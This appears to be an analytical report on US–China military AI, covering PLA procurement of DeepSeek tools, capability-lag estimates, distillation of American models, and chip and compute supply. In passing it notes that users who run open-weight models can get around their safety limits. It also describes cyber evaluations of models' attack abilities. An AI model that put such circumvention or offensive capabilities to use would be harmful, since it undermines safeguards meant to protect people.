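The Chinese company DeepSeek releases open-weight models, so a PLA unit can run one on an isolated network and adapt it. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of PLA procurement documents from six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek. In a report carried by BusinessWorld, Reuters said it had seen a dozen such tenders and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify all the documents Jamestown found.

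Some requests are for office work. In August 2025 a unit wanted DeepSeek to translate, draft documents, answer questions and compare images, according to McFaul and Bresnick. Other requests are closer to combat, including one for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range, a practice network for hackers, where DeepSeek would help with "intelligent attack".

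In November 2026, a joint report by the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described a very similar cyber range. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). They also reported that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the Beijing offices of Zhipu, another leading developer, several times. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a working channel between the unit and Zhipu, and did not say what the visitors discussed.

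### What China has displayed, exercised and fielded

China has displayed a wide range of unmanned weapons. At the Beijing parade of September 2025, the PLA showed ground robots, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Two newer systems appear in the USCC's 2026 report, as summarised by the Syrian state news agency SANA (2026):

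- **Atlas** is a system for launching and directing a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with each other.
- **Jiutian** is a large unmanned aircraft that can carry small drones and release them in flight. It first flew in December 2025. Its state-owned maker claims a range of 7,000 kilometres, which would let it bring short-range drones to a distant battle.

Neither display shows that a swarm would keep working while an enemy jammed its radio links and shot at it. Jiutian would also be an easy target, since it is big, has no stealth and would have to fly close enough to the enemy for its small drones to reach them.

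Exercises are stronger evidence than tenders or parades because they show that real units have tried AI tools. In 2026 the PLA practised combining manned and unmanned units, recognising targets with AI and dividing those targets among weapons, according to SANA's account of the USCC report. Commanders also used decision-support software. The account does not cover how often the software was right or whether anyone was trying to deceive it.

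Evidence that military AI is in regular service is thin. The Pentagon reported that in 2024 China kept investing in AI for unmanned systems, intelligence, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns, according to DefenseScoop (2025), but investment does not show that its forces are using the technology. Fox News' *Sen. Hagerty highlights 'serious threats' AI poses as US, China competition escalates*, drawing on the USCC's 2025 report, said that China had unveiled an AI-powered jamming system that could reach radars as far away as Alaska, and was now deploying "6G-based platforms across its armed forces". Engineers have not yet finished the 6G standard, so the second claim probably describes prototypes.

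### The PLA's weak points

China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so the PLA has little combat data of its own for training AI or checking whether it works. According to SANA, Chinese researchers consider the lack of varied, realistic data an obstacle to training unmanned systems to recognise what they see. The USCC thinks lessons from Russian drones in Ukraine could help fill the gap. Probasco and colleagues found a tender for software to translate Ukrainian documents and images, which suggests the PLA is interested in that war. But training a drone on footage of tanks in Ukrainian fields won't help it much to tell an American destroyer from a container ship.

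Chinese defence experts have also worried about computer networks and whether officers can trust AI. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) found many such doubts in a review of dozens of their journal articles. These writers may exaggerate problems to win funding, but their concerns help correct the impression given by the parades.

For about a decade, Chinese military newspapers have complained of the "five incapables": some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make a decision, deploy troops or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues think these weaknesses are one reason the PLA wants AI to advise commanders. A good system might help a weak officer avoid obvious mistakes, but an officer who can't judge a situation may also struggle to notice when the system is wrong. AI could also let senior leaders keep decisions in their own hands, which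 would leave units in trouble once jamming cut them off.

Xi's purges probably make this worse. A US general cited by The Washington Times (2026) said they have reached operational commanders as well as national military leaders. In January 2026 the authorities announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general and one of its last leaders with combat experience. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may prefer to follow a machine's advice, or wait for orders, rather than answer for their own decisions. This is an inference, and nobody outside China can measure the effect.

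### American strategy and programmes

American military policy in 2026 is to adopt AI quickly and fix problems along the way. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI Acceleration Strategy. The strategy set up seven lead projects, including one to test swarm tactics and another to build AI agents for planning and targeting. Hegseth told the department to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their release, and created a board that could waive internal rules. He argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that may not do quite what its users intend.

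In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to its roughly three million staff for office work. A press release about one addition promised a "decisive information advantage" from live posts on the social network X, according to DefenseScoop. That claim is salesmanship, and access to a chatbot doesn't mean staff use it well. Still, no public evidence shows the PLA offering language models on this scale.

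The Maven Smart System is much further along. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a permanent programme with its own budget line. American officers are also learning from the war with Iran where the system fails under pressure, which the PLA can't learn from an exercise.

#### Drones

The American record on drones is weaker. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to deter China. Replicator had delivered hundreds by the deadline. The Pentagon then moved the work to a new group for autonomous warfare.

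A later programme, Drone Dominance, is for small attack drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. The Pentagon held the programme's first competition in February 2026 and planned to order 30,000 drones at first, then hundreds of thousands by 2027.

The larger LUCAS drone, which costs about $35,000 and resembles Iran's Shahed, would be more useful over the distances around Taiwan. US forces first used it in combat at the start of the Iran war, only months after sending it to the Middle East. American procurement can therefore move fast when a design is simple and the military needs it urgently. But the CSET researchers think the usual process is much too slow, and Hvylya quotes them as saying it has long "moved at a glacial pace".

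### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy also led to a public fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers, whose Claude model was already running on classified networks. Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions in its contract for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

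The Pentagon argued that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. A missile manufacturer does not choose the targets, and elected leaders, unlike Anthropic's managers, answer to voters. Officials said they had no plans for illegal surveillance and that existing policy requires human judgement over the use of force. They also worried about discovering a supplier's objections in the middle of an operation.

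Anthropic replied that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved. It also argued that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. The government can legally buy large amounts of data about Americans, and AI could combine those scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The company said neither exception had ever held up a mission, as far as it knew.

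Both sides had a reasonable point. A military has to know its tools will work when it needs them, but the people who built a model may know best where it fails. A narrower question was whether the government could punish a supplier for refusing its terms when it could have bought from someone else.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally named the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Anthropic said the formal letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement and covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon.

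Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law. The two rulings let Anthropic keep working with other agencies but left it shut out of Pentagon contracts while the litigation continued. OpenAI had meanwhile reached an agreement with the Pentagon that allowed all lawful uses but, according to OpenAI, ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

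The PLA has less to fear from a supplier's objections than the Pentagon does. DeepSeek cannot withdraw a model that a military unit has already downloaded, and a Chinese company would take a great risk by publicly refusing the armed forces. But American forces can choose from several of the world's strongest models, so losing one supplier would set them back, but they could still use AI.

### Who is ahead, task by task

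The evidence is stronger for the United States than for China. American systems have a public record in war, although much of it comes from the Pentagon and its contractors. Chinese systems appear mostly in tenders, parades and state media, and much of the interpretation comes from American researchers and politicians who worry about China. China may have better systems in secret, but those it displays may be less capable than they look, since an armed force has good reason to show off equipment that isn't ready.

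| Task | Who is ahead | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets and planning strikes | United States | Good. Maven has worked at large scale in war, but not against an enemy as strong as China. The PLA has tried similar tools in exercises. |
| Staff work with language models | Probably the United States | Fair. The Pentagon offers models to nearly all its staff. PLA tenders show demand, not how many people use the models. |
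| Building small drones in large numbers | China | Good for factory capacity, poor for how many AI-guided drones the PLA owns. |
| Drone swarms | Unclear | Weak. China has displayed more, but neither country has shown a large swarm working under attack. |
| Tracking submarines and satellites | Probably the United States | Weak. PLA tenders suggest that China is trying to catch up, but both sides keep their best sensors secret. |
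| AI in cyber attacks | Unknown | Very weak. PLA units have asked for tools, and neither government reveals its best ones. |
| Trying out new ideas quickly | Possibly China | Fair. The PLA issues many small, short contracts, but few of the results are public. |

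## How far behind are China's AI models?

In late 2026, the best Chinese AI models performed about as well as American models had six or seven months earlier. Careful estimates of the gap that year range from about four to eight months, and the gap changes whenever a company in either country releases a strong model.

### Measuring a lag in months

Epoch AI, an American research organisation, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures China's lag as the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. From 2023 to late 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed OpenAI's GPT-4.

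Small choices in method can change the estimated gap by months. Epoch measures the gap from the last day on which the best American model was no better than the Chinese one, and treats scores within one point as equal. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and no American model beat it by more than one point until Gemini 3 Pro in November. A Chinese model that reached 150 in mid-May 2026 would be six months behind by Epoch's rule, but nine months behind if the gap were measured from GPT-5's release.

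Some widely quoted figures for the gap are percentage differences in test scores. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's AI Index, and The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gave Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 per cent for July. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent. These percentages are a poor guide to how many months or years China is behind unless one knows how fast scores are rising. The gap also shrinks when a test becomes too easy for all the models.

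### DeepSeek V4 and the choice of tests

Estimates of the gap depend heavily on the tests used. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, to be about eight months behind the American frontier and roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of only two months.

CAISI's method comes from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. The chance *p* that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

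p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, assuming that a model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. It then converts ability to a scale on which every extra 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

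The gap varied widely between tests. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on a mathematics contest where GPT-5.5 scored 100, but 32 per cent on a set of hacking challenges where GPT-5.5 scored 71. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that developers could not easily have trained on. That makes its estimate more convincing than DeepSeek's, although CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments. CAISI also found that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

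### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reflected the reaction. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

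Kimi K3 came first in a ranking where people compare web pages built by different models. But The Decoder reported that the model solved only about 39 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent.

Kimi K3's cyber results were also well short of the frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already averaged 22 in April, so the lag on this task was at least three months. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American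 models did so in about half the cases.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 lagged the US frontier on two indexes. The lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives heavy weight to office-style tasks and short coding problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index, based on a preliminary score. Kimi K3 also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests for which Moonshot itself published results, but none of the 35 covered cyber attacks and few involved serious mathematics.

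All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 thinks American companies were holding back stronger models in July because of their potential for misuse, which would make the real gap larger than the gap between released models. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, though they have less computing power to build them.

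### The estimates compared

The lag had probably narrowed by mid-2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in cyber tasks at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The institute's newer figure is 4 to 7 months, but it rests mainly on short tests. Clark (2026) noted in *Import AI 465* that the lag was somewhat longer on simulated attacks with many steps.

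By late November, American models had pulled ahead again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch estimate that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was six to seven months behind. It also reported Artificial Analysis scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the leading Chinese model, and 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which accounts for some of that difference.

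| Estimate | Chinese models | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including cyber and mathematics | About 8 |
| DeepSeek's results, as read by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chosen by DeepSeek | About 2 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, mostly Chinese | Epoch's index | 4 on average since January |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber only | 4 to 7 |
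| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Epoch's index, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | GLM 5.3 | Not stated | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI's four-month estimate may understate how far behind China's models were. They trailed by an average of 8 points over the same period, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months.

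Politicians and executives give a much wider range. In September President Trump said the United States led "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that works on AI risk, reports that his former AI adviser David Sacks had earlier put the lead at six to nine months, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wanted to sell China more chips, said China was "nanoseconds behind".

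No estimate in the table supports Trump's figure, though it is easier to defend as a forecast of how long China will need to match today's best American model. When Kimi K3 came out, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model's announcement.

Some Chinese developers are more pessimistic than their companies' test results would suggest. Tang Jie of Zhipu said the gap may be "actually widening", as quoted in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The head of Alibaba's Qwen models gave Chinese companies a "20% or less" chance of beating OpenAI, according to the newsletter TheWhiteBox. Both men want more chips, so they had a reason to stress their lack of them.

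### How distillation works

Distillation lets a developer learn from a stronger model without repeating all the work that went into it. The developer writes many questions or tasks, sends them to the stronger model (the "teacher"), and records the answers and, where it can, the reasoning behind them. After removing the bad answers, the developer trains its own model (the "student") to produce similar text. It then tests the student and collects more examples in the areas where the student is weak.

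AI companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that copy a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

Distillation does not need much data. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens, or pieces of words, are enough to pass on much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 model. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a difficult science test. A student model of nearly the same active size scored 62.1, but one about 25 times smaller scored only 33.8. Epoch guesses that distillation can make a developer's computing power go several times further, though probably not ten times.

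Distillation has limits even when the student model is large. Advanced reasoning usually also requires reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes and failures, and that takes a lot of computing power. A student may also do well on familiar tests and badly elsewhere. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weak cyber results. That is plausible, because the public versions of American models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves a student little to copy.

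### Accusations and denials

The US government accuses half a dozen Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The companies include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.AI) and Alibaba's AI unit, according to The Straits Times.

Anthropic has made the most specific claims. It says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, according to 80,000 Hours. If each averaged 1,000 tokens, that would be about 150 billion tokens, far more than the 4 billion in Epoch's example. According to NDTV, Anthropic also says Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own. That would be deceptive, but it is a different offence from training on the answers, and it involved far fewer messages.

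These figures come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check, and the company competes with the firms it accuses. Some of the suspicious accounts may belong to ordinary users, since merchants on the Chinese shopping site Taobao sell access to Claude through foreign servers, according to NDTV. Still, at least one Chinese developer has very likely distilled Claude, because distillation is cheap and useful.

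Beijing calls the accusations groundless and says Washington applies a "double standard". That charge has some force, since American companies trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware.

### The lag without American help

China's models would probably be about a year behind if its developers could not learn from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months, compared with six or seven now. 80,000 Hours gives almost the same figures and attributes the difference to distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), based on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk also draws on the institute's research, so the two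 estimates may share a source.

Analysts differ on how Chinese developers stay close behind American ones. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Besides distilling American models, Chinese developers read American research, buy similar training data and avoid ideas that have already failed elsewhere. Blocking distillation would stop only some of this. Chan told Congress that distillation improves models "to a limited extent" and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that analysts see efficiency as part of the explanation.

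The estimate of about 13 months assumes that Chinese companies can buy, smuggle or rent American chips. Nobody seems to have published a figure for the lag without those chips, but numbers from 80,000 Hours allow a rough guess. The group puts American computing power at 16 times China's, or four doublings, so a lag of 13 months works out at a little over three months per doubling. It also expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Losing them would leave China with a third of that computing power, adding roughly five months and bringing the lag to about 18. Chinese chips might replace some of what was lost, but losing so much hardware might also slow research by more than this calculation implies.

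In autumn 2026, Washington tightened the rules on renting chips abroad, and American companies made their models harder to copy through distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has delayed releases for lack of chips and that DeepSeek is struggling with the new barriers to distillation, and suggests the lag could grow to nine months. If Chinese developers depend on American models and chips as much as these estimates imply, the lag should widen clearly during 2027.

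### What the lag means for armed forces

A seven-month lag is short compared with the time it takes to put a weapon into service, or with the almost nine years Maven took. By the time a military has tested a system and trained people to use it, the model inside may be several generations old.

How often a force updates its software can therefore matter as much as which country has the best model. Suppose American units install the newest American model every two years, and Chinese units install the newest Chinese model every year. On average, the American units' model will have been in use for 12 months and the Chinese units' model for six. If Chinese models lag American ones by seven months, the Chinese units' model is equivalent to an American model about 13 months old, which leaves the American units only about one month ahead. Cyber units are the main exception, because they can start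 using a new model within days.

Open weights reduce the lead further, because they let either military use the other country's models. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some from a PLA academy, described a military chatbot built on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. The Pentagon could use Chinese models in the same way, though it would have to worry about hidden flaws. Safety limits would not stop either military, because users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around them, as CAISI notes.

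Running a model still takes chips. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. An armed force has fewer users than a public chatbot, but it would need its own secure hardware, and enough of it to keep working in a war. Beijing's proposed export rules could keep future Chinese models from foreign armed forces, but weights already downloaded can't be recalled.

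## How much AI computing power does China have, and can it make its own chips?

In late 2026, Chinese companies had access to AI chips with roughly the computing power of 5 million Nvidia H100s. The United States probably had six or seven times as much. China makes its own AI chips, but they are slower than Nvidia's and there are far fewer of them. Epoch AI estimates that the 2026 output of Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, will total less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

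Researchers count compute in H100-equivalents, so a chip half as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as half an H100. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022, and it can do nearly 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second. The unit leaves out memory and software, which often determine how much of a chip's speed its owner gets in practice.

### Where China's compute comes from

The most detailed public estimate is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026. It uses sales data for legal purchases and Chinese-made chips, and simulations for smuggled and rented ones. A companion piece, *A Demand-Side Analysis*, instead estimates how much compute Chinese models and their users would need. Both arrive at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though both writers warn that their estimates could be wrong.

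The Institute for Progress has a newer and higher total of 4.6 million, the Russian outlet ServerNews reported in autumn 2026. The institute estimates that smuggled chips make up a fifth of the supply, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. That would be about 900,000 chips.

| Source of compute | ChinaTalk, April 2026 (90% range) | Institute for Progress, late 2026 |
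|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 (560,000–1.1 million) | About 2.7 million, together with legal imports |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 (395,000–570,000) | Included above |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | About 900,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million (600,000–1.8 million) | About 1 million |
| **Total** | **2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million)** | **4.6 million** |

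Adding Huawei's estimated 2026 output to the April figure would bring Chinese-made chips to nearly 1.8 million by the end of the year, or almost 40 per cent of the newer total.

Most of the legal imports are chips that Nvidia weakened to meet US rules. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100s because they do arithmetic slowly. But the H20 moves data in and out of memory very quickly, so it may be better than an H100 at running finished models. Washington has allowed sales of the stronger H200 since January, but Beijing has discouraged companies from buying it. In August, the market research firm TrendForce (2026) still considered deliveries highly uncertain. This year, Chinese firms have instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits, according to 80,000 Hours.

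Estimates of smuggling vary the most. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity reached China. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts with its server and cooling, so that would be roughly a million H100s, or the equivalent of more if many of the chips are newer. A single new case can change these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after one alleged plot came to light.

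Rented chips are especially useful to China because they are modern and sit in large clusters. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they make up a fifth of all Chinese compute, but a third of the compute in clusters big enough to train frontier models. That third is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Three data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia, hold nearly all the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The American rule of 16 November targets such rentals. In a war, China would probably lose access to these chips first, because they are in other countries.

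ChinaTalk counts the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s inside China, excluding rented chips. An official figure, which a ChinaTalk reader found in a government speech, allows a rough check. It put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, which equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials measured it at 16-bit precision, as is usual in China.

### Why the published ratios differ

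According to ServerNews, the 16 to 1 ratio from 80,000 Hours is based on an Institute for Progress figure that covers only training compute. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, compares all the AI chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is located. It puts that ratio at 6 or 7 to 1 in 2027, unless Washington enforces its controls much more strictly.

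Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent, about 14 times as much.

| Ratio | American side | Chinese side | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or 7 to 1 (Rhodium Group) | All AI chips installed in the country | All compute Chinese firms can use, including chips abroad | 2027, forecast |
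| About 14 to 1 (from Epoch AI's figures) | Chips owned by five companies | Chips owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled or rented ones | End of 2025 |
| About 16 to 1 (80,000 Hours) | Compute for training | Compute for training | 2026 |
| About 25 to 1 (Epoch AI) | One year's output from Nvidia | One year's output from Huawei | 2026 |
| About 50 to 1 (80,000 Hours) | One year's output, whole country | One year's output, whole country | 2026 |

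Smuggled and rented chips account for most of the gap between the ownership ratio and Rhodium's. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the five American companies owned about 14 million and Chinese companies about 1 million. Adding ChinaTalk's estimates for smuggled and rented chips raises the Chinese figure to about 2.5 million and lowers the ratio to about 6 to 1.

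Much of the difference between the 7 to 1 and 16 to 1 ratios comes from counting only the compute available for training. According to ChinaTalk's November figures, only about 60 per cent of Chinese compute sits in clusters large enough for frontier training. If nearly all American compute sits in such clusters, an overall ratio of 7 to 1 becomes almost 12 to 1 for training. Chinese companies may also need a larger share of their chips to serve customers, which would leave less for training.

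Rhodium's ratio is the best guide to how much AI each country can run, and the training ratio is the best guide to which can build the strongest models. The production ratios show what would happen over several years if China had to rely on its own factories. In both countries, dozens of competing companies hold the chips, so none of these ratios describes a single pool that a government controls.

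### Chipmaking without extreme ultraviolet light

Huawei designs its Ascend chips but relies mainly on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to make them. SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet ones, whose light has a wavelength about 14 times as long. To print details too fine for a single exposure with that light, SMIC splits the pattern across several exposures. This takes more time, costs more, and makes misaligned layers more likely.

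SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain behind by about a factor of two until at least 2030.

China still depends on foreign suppliers even for older lithography machines. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) argue that Chinese chipmakers can get these machines by declaring a harmless use. Fedasiuk and Torres want the United States and its allies to block sales to the whole country and to stop ASML from servicing machines already there. A servicing ban could hurt Chinese chipmakers sooner than a sales ban, because the machines need regular maintenance and spare parts.

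China is also trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese machines to make a difference before 2030. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* puts China at least ten years behind in making the best chips. Epoch AI estimates a lag of three to four years in the performance of finished chips, which Huawei can improve by putting more silicon into each one.

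#### How many chips on a wafer work

Chipmakers print many copies of a processor, called dies, on a round slice of silicon called a wafer. Tiny defects land at random, and one can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often. If *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of a die, the share that works, known as the yield, is roughly:

yield = e<sup>−DA</sup>

In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and AI chips often use dies of about that size.

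Huawei probably made the dies smaller in its newest chip to increase the yield. The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400. By the yield formula, the change raises the yield from 18 to 35 per cent. In practice, a designer can save some damaged dies by switching off the faulty part.

On the same numbers, Huawei would need about 3,600 wafers a month from SMIC to make the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If 35 per cent work, that gives roughly 50 good dies, enough for 25 chips at two dies each. SMIC does not publish its capacity for such advanced chips, but outside estimates put it at tens of thousands of wafers a month, and Huawei's processors share that with phone chips and other customers. Hindustan Times calls the capacity limited and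 slow to expand. Even so, Huawei could probably get more processors this year if it had enough memory to go with them.

### The memory shortage

Huawei's main bottleneck, according to Epoch AI, is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked chips that keep a processor supplied with data.

Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before an American ban in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, China will depend on smugglers and on CXMT, its largest memory maker.

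CXMT is expanding its HBM production fast from a very low base. It was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. But according to Hindustan Times, only a fifth of the HBM3 that CXMT makes is usable, and South Korean companies began shipping that generation in 2022. If CXMT raised the usable share to three-fifths, it would triple its supply of HBM3 from the same number of wafers.

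Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if China smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it made in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, Huawei would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but at least 13 times what Huawei makes now.

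### One year of Ascend chips, counted in H100s

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, of three types. The conversion to H100s needs only the number of each type and its speed:

- **The Ascend 950** does about 1,000 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision and the H100 does 1,979 trillion, so each counts as 0.505 of an H100. The PR and DT versions have the same processor but different memory.
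- **The Ascend 910C** doesn't support that precision, so researchers compare it with the H100 at 16 bits. ChinaTalk's figures imply 0.77 of an H100.

| Chip | Where the memory comes from | Number of chips | H100s per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM (240,000 chips) and smuggled HBM (80,000) | 320,000 | 0.505 | 162,000 |
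| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 0.77 | 331,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | | **872,000** |

Epoch AI itself estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips that year, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or an average of 3.9 H100s per chip. Huawei's output for the year would therefore match about 225,000 of Nvidia's current chips, roughly the number Nvidia sells in two weeks.

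Memory speed might be a fairer way to compare chips for running models. Nvidia's H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 1.6 for Huawei's 950PR, 3.2 for its 910C and 4 for its 950DT. By this measure, the same 1.5 million Ascends equal about 1.15 million H100s. That improves Huawei's position only slightly, to around 5 per cent of Nvidia's output.

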